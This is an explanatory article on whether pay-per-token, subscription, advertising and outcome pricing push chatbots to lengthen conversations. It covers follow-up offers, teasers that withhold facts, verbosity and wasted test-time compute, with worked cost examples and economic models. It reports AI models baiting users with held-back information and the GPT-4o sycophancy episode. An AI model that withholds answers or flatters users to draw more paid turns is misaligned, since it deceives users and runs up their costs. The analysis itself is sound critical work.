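# Engagement incentives in pay-per-token AI products and their effect on how models answer

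## What does it mean to say that pricing shapes how an AI answers?

Pay-per-token pricing is a way of selling access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The customer pays a fixed price for each token, a short piece of text, that the model reads or writes. Longer conversations use more tokens and so bring in more revenue. This raises the question of whether the pricing leads models to write more than the task needs, or to end with questions, offers and hints that draw another message from the user. This is part of a wider debate about engagement, meaning how much people use a product, which companies measure by messages, session length or return visits. Researchers who study interfaces have long used the term "dark patterns" for designs that mislead or pressure people into actions they might not otherwise take, and some now look for such patterns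 in the wording of chatbot replies.

### One question, three endings

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A plain answer says to boil it for ten to twelve minutes and then put it in cold water to stop the cooking. A second answer gives the same advice and adds, "If you like, I can also give you times for soft-boiled eggs." A third gives the time, leaves out the cold water, and ends with "There's one mistake people make right after boiling that turns the yolk grey. Want to know what it is?"

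Both closing lines are follow-up invitations, which are endings that prompt another message. The line about soft-boiled eggs is a proactive offer, which proposes related work the user did not request. The line about the grey yolk is a teaser, also called chatbait, which hints at useful information but withholds it until the user asks. Another kind of follow-up invitation is the clarifying question, which asks for information the model needs to do the task. For example, if a user wants a train to Newport, the model needs to ask which one because there are several Newports.

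ChatGPT has produced both offers and teasers. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes a full explanation of heart valve surgery, followed by a list of further topics under the words "If you want, I can also explain". The writer called this ending clickbait, although by the same account the explanation left nothing out. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" that stylists make, without saying what it was.

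Researchers also categorise these replies differently. The post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* separates replies that just answer or ask for clarification, those that make a proactive offer, and those that contain engagement bait. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for unhealthy social behaviour in chatbots, uses a broader category, "engagement hooks", which covers any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for. Read literally, that includes the polite offer of soft-boiled times, so a count of engagement hooks measures something different from a count of engagement bait.

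Whether an invitation to continue serves the user depends on what the next message would add and what the user must spend to get it. A clarifying question is worth asking when a wrong guess would waste a long answer, but it is a nuisance when one extra line could have covered both cases. A proactive offer makes sense when the further work is long and only some people want it, as with rewriting a whole report. The alternative is sometimes verbosity, meaning more length than a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. But an offer that appears under every answer is clutter. Teasers are the hardest to defend, because the missing fact is often no longer than the hint. Quizzes and tutoring are exceptions, because the user may want the answer held back.

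Users' reactions are an imperfect guide to which invitations serve them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, across eleven scenarios. Participants readily spotted privacy intrusions and commercial agendas, but they often missed subtler tactics, such as flattery and verbosity, or took them as normal chatbot behavior. A minority preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is small, but it suggests that a lack of complaints doesn't prove an ending helps.

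### What the seller counts

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. Sellers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the customer supplies, and another for output tokens, which the model generates. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, working text that comes before the visible answer. OpenAI bills these as output but does not show them in the answer, so a two-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

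Prices differ widely between models. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, a 2026 overview of AI pricing, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.87. At the GPT-5.5 price, a visible answer of 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens, costs about 0.6 cents.

A conversation uses more tokens than its new messages contain. OpenAI's developer guide to managing conversations describes each text request as "independent and stateless". The model carries nothing over from the previous request, so it has to process the earlier messages again whenever the user sends a new one. If a 20-token question gets a 200-token answer that ends in a teaser, and the user replies with a five-token "yes, tell me", the model processes 225 tokens of input before it writes anything new. Developers can send only the latest message if they let OpenAI store the conversation,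 but OpenAI still bills them for all the earlier input.

Caching can lower the cost because the seller reuses its processing of text the model has already read, and may charge less for it. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Responses API vs Completions*, these savings may begin once the context passes 1,000 tokens. A short exchange, such as one about an egg, is far below that length.

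Developers and companies that connect their own software to a model typically pay per token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, often with limits on use. Credits are an allowance that runs down as the customer uses the product. In June 2026, GitHub began to move its coding assistant Copilot to credits based on actual token use. Free products can earn money from advertising, and Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service was testing advertisements in the form of "sponsored follow-up questions". Usage-based pricing covers any charge that rises with use, whether the seller counts tokens, deducts credits or adds a metered charge to a subscription.

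The heart valve list and the haircut teaser above both came from ChatGPT, which consumers use for free or for a monthly fee. These users normally pay nothing extra for another turn, so billing them per token cannot directly explain either ending.

### Where a style comes from

A chatbot's habits, such as ending replies with an offer of more help, come from how it is developed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then fine-tune it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. If those responses tend to end with "let me know if you'd like more detail", the model will probably end its replies that way too, even if no one considered engagement.

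In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The scores can reflect many things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Preference training is the part that pushes the model towards answers that people, or models imitating their judgments, rate higher. If raters find a closing offer considerate, preference training will lead the model to add such offers to more of its answers, including ones where they have no use.

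One of two further influences on the finished model is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually where the user cannot see them. The operator may not be the company that trained the model. In its first Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) distinguished its own messages from those of application developers, so a firm that builds on the model can ask for a different style. Operators can also change system prompts quickly, so a habit that comes from one can appear or disappear without retraining.

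The other is the A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The test influences which version the company releases but does not alter either one, so the released version keeps all its behaviors, including those that no one examined.

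### Designed and emergent optimisation

A style that increases use can come about in two ways. The first is designed engagement optimisation, in which someone chooses a style or a training target because it increases use. For example, a product manager might add "end with a hook" to the system prompt after seeing that hooks produce more messages. Training a model to maximise session length also counts, even if the team doesn't know what phrasing will result.

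In emergent engagement optimisation, a style that increases use arises or persists through training, testing or selection, though nobody chose it for that purpose. For example, a company might compare two versions of a model and release the one whose users come back more often. That version might also end more of its answers with a question, though nobody on the team has looked at the endings. The return rate here is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants, such as usefulness. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. People do return to useful products, but they may also return for other reasons, and a return rate alone does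 not separate the two.

An emergent style becomes a designed one if the team later notices the closing questions and keeps them because usage would otherwise fall. The two can look identical from outside, which is partly why Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in chatbots by their effect on users, whether or not the developer intended it.

Because of this distinction, a company's assurances about design can't fully settle how its models will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The same document acknowledges that training can teach behaviour the company did not intend, so a style that nobody designed could still emerge even if the commitment is sincere.

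Something similar happened in April 2025, with flattery rather than closing questions, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released the update. Within days, it changed the system prompt and withdrew the update. According to OpenAI, nobody had set out to make the model flatter people. The episode is good evidence that an unplanned style can get through training, review and user tests at a large company, but it isn't evidence about pricing, because OpenAI attributed the problem to a mix of training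 signals.

### Three claims and the chain between them

People who discuss chatbait tend to conflate three claims. The incentive claim is that sellers gain from longer conversations. Lila Shroff made a version of it in The Atlantic, in a passage that appears in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*: OpenAI and its peers "have plenty to gain from keeping users hooked". The style claim is that models have habits that lengthen conversations. Shroff's examples, such as a request for headache tips that ended in prodding follow-up questions, bear on this claim. The causal claim is that models have these habits because sellers gain from longer conversations. The first two claims don't prove the third, because a model could have picked up its closing offers from polite human writers, even at a company that would earn more if people asked less.

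For pay-per-token pricing to be the cause, each of the following has to hold:

1. The seller earns more from a longer conversation after paying for the computing it uses, and goes on earning more once customers have had time to react to the bill.
2. That gain influences something that sets style: a manager's decision, a training target, a metric in an A/B test, or the choice of which version to release.
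3. Invitations or longer answers raise whatever that process rewards, and the process is sensitive enough to pick them up.
4. The resulting habits survive into the product that people use, despite system prompts, complaints and any training for brevity.
5. The habits would be weaker if the same seller charged in another way.

If any link fails, the causal claim fails too, though the incentive claim and the style claim may still be true. The links can also involve different companies. For example, a firm may buy tokens from a model developer and sell its own customers a flat subscription. That firm pays for every extra turn, so it may instruct the model to give short answers in its system prompt, while the developer that trained the model earns more from long ones.

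Evidence about engagement in general bears mainly on the second, third and fourth links. If a company selects models by how often users return, and those models ask more questions, engagement has shaped their style, but the company might have made the same selection while selling subscriptions or advertising. Testing the fifth link requires a comparison in which little besides the payment differs, such as one model under two billing schemes, or the same product before and after its seller changes how it charges.

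## Does selling by the token reward a longer conversation?

When a seller charges by the token, its profit over any period is the product of four quantities:

profit = questions asked × turns per question × tokens per turn × margin per token

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The margin is the price of a token minus its computing cost, averaged over input and output. The equation is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that any company tries to lengthen conversations, but it helps show where a closing line could make or lose money.

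A follow-up invitation mainly raises the number of turns per question, because every user who accepts adds one. It also raises the tokens per turn, since the invitation itself uses tokens and each later turn includes the earlier text as input. The average margin may fall a little, because this repeated text is sold at the lower input price. The number of questions could rise or fall. People who find the offers useful may bring more of their work to the model, while those who find them tiresome, or who look at the bill, may ask less or switch to a rival. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, found that 55 to 60% of paying users said they would change their behaviour after a 25% price rise.

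### What an accepted offer is worth

Suppose a seller charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 500-token question then costs the customer $0.0015 and a 600-token answer costs $0.009, or $0.0105 in all. The answer ends with an offer of more help, which the user accepts in 10 tokens. The model must then read the question, its own answer and the 10 new tokens, so the customer pays about $0.0033 for 1,110 tokens of input. Another 600-token answer brings the cost of the second turn to about $0.0123, which is 17% more than the first.

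If one user in five accepts the offer, the average question brings in about $0.0130 instead of $0.0105, a gain of 23%. Revenue falls only if the offers drive away enough users to cut the number of questions by more than about 19%. The break-even point is the same for profit if the margin is the same percentage of the input and output prices.

The offer's own tokens add to the gain. If the offer is 25 tokens long, the seller earns nearly $0.0004 from it on every question, whether or not the user accepts. Prompt caching reduces the gain. If the cached text sells at a tenth of the normal input price, an illustrative discount, the second turn brings in $0.0094 rather than $0.0123.

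| One user in five accepts | Revenue per question | Gain over no offer | Fall in questions that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $0.0130 | 23% | 19% |
| With a 25-token offer | $0.0134 | 27% | 21% |
| With cached history at a tenth of the price | $0.0124 | 18% | 15% |
| With both | $0.0127 | 21% | 18% |

Caching also lowers the seller's costs, so profit may fall less than revenue, or even rise, depending on how much of the saving the seller passes on to customers.

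The acceptance rate is an assumption, and the calculation counts every accepted offer as a turn that would not otherwise have happened. If half of those who accept would have asked the same thing unprompted, the basic gain shrinks to about 12%. Others may be asking something they would otherwise have asked later as a new question, which would raise the number of turns per question but reduce the number of questions.

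A teaser, which hints at a fact but withholds it, can earn the seller more than a complete answer. Suppose the fact takes 40 tokens. Including it in the first answer earns the seller $0.0006. If the user has to ask for it, the seller charges for the whole conversation again as input, plus the 40 tokens, for a total of about $0.0039. Ignoring the tokens in the hint, the teaser earns more once about 15% of users ask for the fact, provided the others keep coming back.

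### A market in which sellers choose how hard a model works

The arithmetic above leaves out how users and other sellers respond. In a real market, users compare sellers and may leave one that runs up their bills. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a market, but for a different way of using more tokens than lengthening the conversation.

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it produces an answer, rather than during training. Reasoning tokens are one form of it. A model can also produce many answers and return the most common one, or the one a separate scoring model rates highest. These methods tend to improve the result, and customers pay for all the tokens.

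In the model, each provider chooses how much compute to use for a given type of task. More compute raises the quality, cost and price of the answer. The user's net value is the quality, expressed in dollars, minus the price. A provider's profit is its market share multiplied by its margin on each query, which is the price of the answer minus the cost of generating it. Market share corresponds to "questions asked" in the equation at the start of this section, and the margin combines the other three terms.

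Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that using more compute on a query always increases the provider's margin, because a provider is unlikely to sell a unit of compute for less than it costs. Under this assumption, only the risk of losing users restrains the provider. Users in the model are either perfectly rational, and always choose the provider that offers the highest net value, or boundedly rational, and choose randomly with a higher chance of picking better offers. A single parameter sets how reliably boundedly rational users pick the best offer.

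A two-provider example in the paper shows what can follow. Provider A gets 70% of answers right in its low-compute mode, at a cost of $0.25, and 90% in its high-compute mode, at a cost of $1. Provider B manages 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. For Provider A this gives:

| Provider A's mode | Value of the accuracy | Price | User's net value | Provider's profit | Net value plus profit |
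|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | $1.40 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| High compute | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

Provider B's best offer leaves the user with $0.375, so the user chooses Provider A in either mode. Provider A therefore uses high compute, which quadruples its profit and halves the user's net value. The extra computing costs $0.75 and produces accuracy worth $0.40, so $0.35 is wasted. Nobody has cheated, because the answers are better and the user still prefers them to anything Provider B sells.

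Artola Velasco and colleagues prove a similar result for the general case. The market has a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own choice alone, and providers who keep making profitable changes, one at a time, reach it after a finite number of steps. With perfectly rational users, the provider able to offer the highest value serves everyone, and it uses as much compute as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. The smaller its lead over that rival, the less compute it can waste. In the example, a Provider B that could offer $0.60 would force Provider A back to its low mode.

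Other economists of AI do not share this assumption about margins. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, describe a monopolist that decides how many tokens to sell in total and has to lower its price to sell more. Suppose the first million tokens would sell for almost $20, each further million lowers the price of every million by $1, and a million tokens cost $4 to produce. Selling 8 million at $12 per million makes a profit of $64, while selling 12 million at $8 makes only $48. The two theories don't contradict each other, because Hao and Merrill's firm chooses overall sales rather than the length of an answer. In their theory, a falling price limits how many tokens the firm sells, while in the other, the limit is that too many tokens drive users to a rival or away from the market.

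### Experiments on simulated markets

To estimate the waste, Artola Velasco and colleagues built markets from real models and simulated users. In one market, nine providers each served a small open model from the Llama or Qwen family and could generate between 1 and 64 answers per question before returning one. In another, three providers served small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and token use on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. They took token prices from Hugging Face's list of providers, assumed that prices were 25% above costs, and chose a dollar value for each point of accuracy. All providers started at the lowest level of compute, then took turns moving towards a more profitable one.

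On the school mathematics questions, with a scoring model choosing among the answers, the nine-provider market reached equilibrium after 44 steps. Its price of anarchy was 1.19, meaning that the greatest possible total benefit to users and providers was 1.19 times the benefit at equilibrium. The market therefore lost 16% of the possible benefit, compared with only about 0.6% in the market for reasoning models.

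The gap between those results partly reflects how the researchers set up the reasoning market. They could not control how long these models reasoned, so they generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them by length into five groups, which stood in for five levels of effort. They also discarded answers that ran past 2,048 tokens or contained almost no reasoning, which left 58.5% of the answers to the school mathematics questions. Removing the longest reasoning limited how much waste could appear in the results.

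The 19% figure changed little when the researchers varied one of its arbitrary inputs. When they assumed that answers from any model with an accuracy below 70% were worthless, the price of anarchy was still 1.18. But the experiment shows what profit-seeking providers would do under assumed costs and values, for models that sell at around ten cents per million tokens. The researchers did not observe any company choosing its compute level this way.

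### Paying for the result

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction as a remedy. The user gives a platform a small set of typical questions, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The platform picks the bid with the highest net value, which is quality minus price. It sets the payment at the quality the winner delivers minus the runner-up's net value. The payment does not depend on the winner's own price, so providers gain nothing by asking for more than their costs. Each provider does best by choosing the level of compute that maximizes quality minus cost.

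In the simulated market of nine providers, the equilibrium was 16 answers per question under ordinary pricing and 2 under the auction. The auction raised users' net value by 29% and total benefit by 25%, but cut providers' profit by 28%. For the reasoning models, profit tripled and users gained 2.8%.

The auction removes waste but doesn't guarantee that users receive the savings. In the two-provider example, Provider A wins with its low mode, at a quality worth $1.40. Provider B bids its cost of $0.50 for a quality worth $1.00, which would leave the user with $0.50. Provider A is therefore paid $0.90, which leaves the user with the same $0.50 and gives Provider A a profit of $0.65. Total benefit returns to $1.15, but the user gets slightly less than the $0.55 under high compute. Users do better when the two leading providers are closely matched.

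An auction also needs someone to measure quality, which is easy for math problems but much harder for a conversation about someone's career. The researchers acknowledge that using the auction beyond well-tested tasks depends on progress in evaluation, and that bidders might collude.

### From compute to conversation

*Test-Time Compute Games* is about how much computing goes into an answer. It has no variable for the number of turns, and its providers cannot end a reply with an offer. Applying its result to follow-up invitations is an inference, and the two cases differ in important ways. A provider can add hidden reasoning without asking the user, but the user has to agree to another turn. Extra compute also tends to improve the answer, whereas a teaser makes the first answer worse by leaving out a part that the provider then sells separately.

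Other researchers have modelled the number of turns directly, though they give the seller less control over it. In *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, Mahmood (2024) treats a conversation as rounds that continue until the user is satisfied. If each round succeeds with probability V, the user needs 1/V rounds on average, and a rational user picks the model with the lowest price per round multiplied by the expected number of rounds. Mahmood assumes a price per prompt and shows that the results also hold for a price per token.

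Suppose two sellers charge one cent per round. One seller's model succeeds in half of its rounds, so a task costs two cents on average. The other's succeeds in 40%, so a task costs 2.5 cents. Mahmood takes these success rates as fixed. But if the better seller could lower its own rate, perhaps by holding back part of each answer, it could stretch the average task from 2 rounds to almost 2.5 and still be cheaper than its rival. In the market for compute, a seller with a lead over its rivals can likewise turn that lead into extra billing.

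He also cites averages of 2.3 rounds per conversation in a dataset that Anthropic released and 1.3 in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. If those figures are typical, many conversations stop after one or two turns, and an offer that one user in five accepts would lengthen them noticeably.

In *Strategic Prompt Pricing for AIGC Services* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the platform earns its price minus its cost on every prompt, so it gains directly from longer exchanges. The user decides how many prompts to send and stops when the next one is no longer worth its price. That point depends on what the researchers call prompt ambiguity, the chance that a prompt fails to convey what the user wants. Suppose a task is worth $1 and each prompt costs 10 cents. A user whose prompts fail 10% of the time sends one. At a failure rate of 70%, the best number is four, because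 each further attempt still adds enough to the chance of success, while at 95% the user sends none because even the first prompt isn't worth its price.

Here, ambiguity is a trait of the user, and the platform controls only the price. If the way a model answered could have a similar effect, the platform would gain by leaving each exchange somewhat unresolved but lose everything if it left too much unresolved. That fits the break-even calculation above, in which turns per question rise and the number of questions asked eventually falls.

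Pricing theory can also leave out the seller's influence on how much computing users need. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a framework in which each user has an overall demand for computing and chooses from a seller's menu of token budgets according to expected needs. This works well if those needs come from the user's tasks, but if the model's closing lines help create them, the user may choose a larger budget partly because of the seller's own product.

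### Moral hazard

Economists call it moral hazard when one party makes a choice that another pays for, and the payer cannot observe the choice well enough to control it. A car owner who hears that the brakes need replacing usually has to trust the mechanic. Similarly, someone who pays for a second answer can rarely tell whether the first could have covered the point.

In *The Token Trap*, the pseudonymous blogger ethancho12 applies this idea to AI pricing by comparing tokens to a lawyer's billable hours. The essay argues that a client can at least read an itemised bill, while a user cannot know whether an extra sentence is there to help or to add to the charge. A water company sets the price of water but cannot make anyone use more, whereas an AI company can release a model that uses more tokens on the same question and call it an improvement. The essay is an opinion piece without data, and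 it discusses longer answers and hidden reasoning, not closing offers. It also doesn't mention that developers can cap the length of an answer or switch to another seller. Still, it is right that an AI company can increase the quantity its customers use, which separates this case from ordinary metering.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) formalises a related problem, in which a client hands a task to an agent that privately chooses which model to use and how many tokens to use. Its solution is a standard linear contract, in which payment rises in a straight line with the result. The paper tests this on benchmark questions with known answers, and its main analysis assumes that checking the result costs nothing. But many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and checking a reply may take longer than reading the next one.

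The user can see a closing offer, ignore it, or accept it and judge whether the new material was any good, but cannot see what the model left out of the first answer. Moral hazard is therefore stronger for teasers, which offer material the model held back, than for offers of separate work. It is strongest when a seller secretly inflates its answers, a form of fraud that *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines.

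### When the incentive holds

Selling by the token rewards a longer conversation only if the seller charges more for an extra turn than it spends running the model for that turn. Hao and Merrill separate the cost of training a model, which is the same however many tokens the firm later sells, from the cost of running it, which grows with every token. A company can therefore lose money overall and still profit from another turn.

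There is little evidence on real margins. Li and colleagues cite a price of about $0.008 per prompt for GPT-4 on Poe, a platform that resells access to many models, and an operating cost of about $0.0036. The margin would be more than half the price, but the model is several generations old and the two figures come from separate sources. The margin may also shrink as a conversation grows, because each new token takes more computing when there is more earlier text to process, while the price per token often stays the same.

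Artola Velasco and colleagues repeated their simulations with margins of 15% and 5%. When the models answered the school mathematics questions by majority vote, equilibrium compute was just as high as with a 25% margin. The researchers held prices constant and gave every provider the same percentage margin, so a lower margin cut the profit from every option by the same proportion and left the ranking of options unchanged. A real seller with a thin margin, however, has little to gain from each turn and may care more about keeping the customer.

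To profit from longer conversations, the seller also needs spare capacity. Another turn costs little more than electricity if the seller's machines are idle, but it displaces someone else's question if they are full. In the worked example, the follow-up turn brings in 17% more than a new question, but the model must read more than twice as much input. If prices are proportional to the computing required, the follow-up earns no more per unit of computing than the question it displaced. *Test-Time Compute Games* models providers without a capacity limit, and a single provider serves the entire market when users are perfectly rational. A seller short of hardware has a reason to prefer brief answers or to raise its prices.

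Finally, users must find it hard to judge what a further turn is worth. The simulations give some support for this condition. In the majority-vote market, providers settled on 4 answers per question when users almost always recognised the best offer, 16 when users were about as reliable as people in laboratory studies of strategic games, and 32 when users were less reliable than that. Users' net value fell by more than a third between the first case and the last. However, these users were comparing providers by average value, which is a different skill from noticing that a particular reply was incomplete. The nearest evidence on that skill is the small study by Shi and colleagues, in which participants often missed verbosity or took it as normal.

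Many customers who pay by the token are better placed than those participants. A company that sends a model thousands of documents can count the tokens per document and test a cheaper rival on the same files. Often its software reads the replies, so no person is there to accept an offer. The number of turns then stays the same, and the seller gains only the price of the closing offer, about 3.6% of the bill in the worked example, until an engineer notices it and tells the model to leave it out. The incentive is stronger where a person reads the answer and someone pays for each further turn, as in a chat application built on another company's model, where the person who accepts the offer may not be the one who sees the bill.

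## Do subscriptions, advertising and competition push the same way?

Many chatbot users do not pay by the token. They use a free version, a monthly subscription or a tool that their employer pays for, and an extra turn affects the seller's profit differently in each case. The table lists the direct effect of one more turn and the reactions that could change the result.

| How the customer pays | Direct effect of one more turn | How customers' reactions could change it |
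|---|---|---|
| Per token | Adds revenue, and profit if the price exceeds the computing cost | High bills may drive the customer away |
| Flat subscription | Adds cost only | Habit may prevent a cancellation |
| Subscription with a usage limit | Adds cost until the limit | At the limit, the user may upgrade, buy credits or leave |
| Free, with advertising | Adds cost, and perhaps a chance to show an ad | Ads or tiresome answers may drive the user away |
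| Per outcome | Adds cost only | The user may accept an offer of another chargeable outcome |

### Flat fees and usage limits

A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber talks, but it can still reward engagement. Suppose an extra turn costs 0.3 cents to run, and a subscriber who stays is worth another $50 in profit. A hundred extra turns a month cost 30 cents, so they pay for themselves if they lower the chance of cancelling that month by 0.6 percentage points. The seller profits from return visits rather than longer conversations, so a short answer that brings the user back tomorrow is worth more than a teaser that adds a turn today, unless the teaser also builds a habit of returning.

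Heavy subscribers can be very expensive to serve. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) describe subscriptions as heavily subsidised and link to an earlier article on how a subscriber can use $8,000 worth of tokens on a $200 Claude plan. They argue that the plans can still make sense as marketing, and attribute part of the recent growth of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to generous allowances.

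Sellers usually limit usage to contain the cost. OpenAI plans to introduce a shared allowance for ChatGPT and Codex on 31 December 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink*. It will apply to the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December* reports that subscribers who reach the limit can wait for the allowance to reset, upgrade, or buy credits. Only upgrades and credits bring in money, so a turn is a cost to OpenAI until it leads someone to buy one or the other. Chats in Instant mode, which uses a fast model for everyday questions, will not count towards the allowance, so a teaser at the end of one can't bring a subscriber closer to the limit.

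### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, as Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported, but only on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, they appear at the end of an answer when a product or service matches the conversation. Each further answer is therefore another place where an ad could appear.

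The average message earns very little from ads. In August, OpenAI said its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT then had about a billion weekly users, the overwhelming majority of them on the free version, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. That comes to roughly $1 per user per year, or a tenth of a cent per message for someone who sends 20 messages a week. Ads earned more than this average where OpenAI showed them, because they had reached only about 40 countries by then.

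Some conversations are also worth far more to advertisers than others. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health during the test, so the answers about headaches and heart valve surgery that drew complaints would not carry ads. An advertising business therefore has more reason to steer people towards subjects advertisers will pay for than to prolong every conversation.

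The incentive from advertising also depends on how advertisers pay. OpenAI is adding tools that trace purchases back to ads, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If advertisers pay for sales, an extra turn that only adds an ad view earns OpenAI little. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company's plans for more formats, objectives and buying options, so the incentive may change. OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, which could make the conversation itself the advertisement.

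An ad can also reduce the company's future business. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model a company that weighs this loss against the ad's revenue. In each period a user asks one question, and the company answers with or without an ad. Both answers cost the same to compute. The ad earns money if the user engages with the answer, but repeated exposure to ads makes the user more likely to leave for good. An ad-free answer earns nothing immediately but adds to the user's experience of the product, and a user with enough experience subscribes.

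The best policy is to show an ad only when its expected revenue at least equals the future value the company gives up by showing it. Suppose an ad earns 2 cents if the user engages with the answer, and 80% of users do. The ad's expected revenue is then 1.6 cents, and the company does better without the ad if it lowers the present value of the user's future payments by more than that. Ads make more sense for users who barely mind them and for questions that advertisers value highly.

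In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first, but lost users faster and gained fewer subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for these losses. Stronger rivals shift the cutoff towards ad-free answers because users can switch to them. However, the proof of this requires an extra condition on how those rivals affect the long-run value of an ad-free answer.

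The company in this model controls only whether an answer carries an ad. It cannot gain by prolonging a conversation, since each user asks one question per period. The same trade-off could apply to teasers, where the immediate gain would be an extra turn and the later loss would be irritation, but both would need to be measured. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that people who have seen many ads subscribe more readily, presumably to escape them, so a company could also profit from making its free version slightly annoying.

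### Paying by outcome

Some sellers charge for a result. The venture capital firm a16z gives examples such as a resolved support conversation, a booked meeting or a processed claim. Each turn before the result then costs the seller money, so it has a reason to answer fully the first time. It also has a reason to count a conversation as resolved too early, which is the opposite of prolonging it with a teaser. Some offers remain, because the seller can still earn money when its support agent proposes a second chargeable service.

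a16z recommends outcome pricing where the seller can show that its product caused the result. For most other AI applications it prefers credits tied to recognisable work, so that a small bug fix costs less than a feature spanning several files. Within each piece of work the incentive is the same as under outcome pricing, because a second attempt at the bug costs the seller computing and earns nothing more.

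a16z's evidence that buyers want such credits is a survey of 50 technical buyers, of whom 27 preferred them and 14 preferred tokens. The sample is small, and a16z is an interested source because it invests in companies that sell AI applications. It points out that such credits may let these companies keep part of the savings when model costs fall.

### Who pays how in late 2026

Business customers moved towards paying by use during 2026. GitHub Copilot used to count "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub called that model unsustainable because the company was absorbing much of the computing cost. GitHub (2026) confirmed on 1 June that all plans had switched to credits based on token use. Copilot Pro still costs $10 a month and includes $10 of credits. GitHub bears the computing cost of turns within that allowance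 and earns extra revenue when users pay for turns beyond it. Ordinary code completions do not use credits.

Subscribers with annual plans kept the old billing scheme until their plans expired, so GitHub has been selling one product billed in two ways. Comparing the two groups' answers comes close to testing whether pricing affects style. But if both groups receive the same model with the same instructions, their answers will look alike whatever GitHub's incentive.

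Anthropic changed its plans for business customers in the spring. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported monthly seat fees of $20 for technical staff and $10 for others. Usage was charged separately, and customers had to commit to a monthly spend. Anthropic has since replaced the two seat types with one. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee includes no usage, and customers pay the standard developer price for every token.

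Customers can set spending limits for each user and for the whole organisation. Anthropic also gives their administrators a dashboard that counts the "member-days lost" to those limits and shows where heavy users may need a higher limit. The dashboard may well increase use, but it does so by influencing the person who sets the budget and requires no change in how Claude answers.

Mixed pricing schemes are common. IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing* quotes an analyst at research firm IDC who sees growth in plans that combine a per-seat fee with usage charges. It also cites a survey by the investment firm Iconiq in which consumption-based pricing rose from 35% to 42%. Seat-based and outcome-based pricing also rose, so many sellers presumably use more than one pricing method. Iconiq has a financial interest in the industry, but GitHub's and Anthropic's billing pages confirm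 the general direction.

Consumers have seen less of this change. Megalaa and colleagues say that subscriptions are still the main way consumers and small businesses pay for AI, though they roughly estimate that subscriptions make up only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid anything in early 2025, according to estimates cited by The Decoder.

### The wrong customers for the theory

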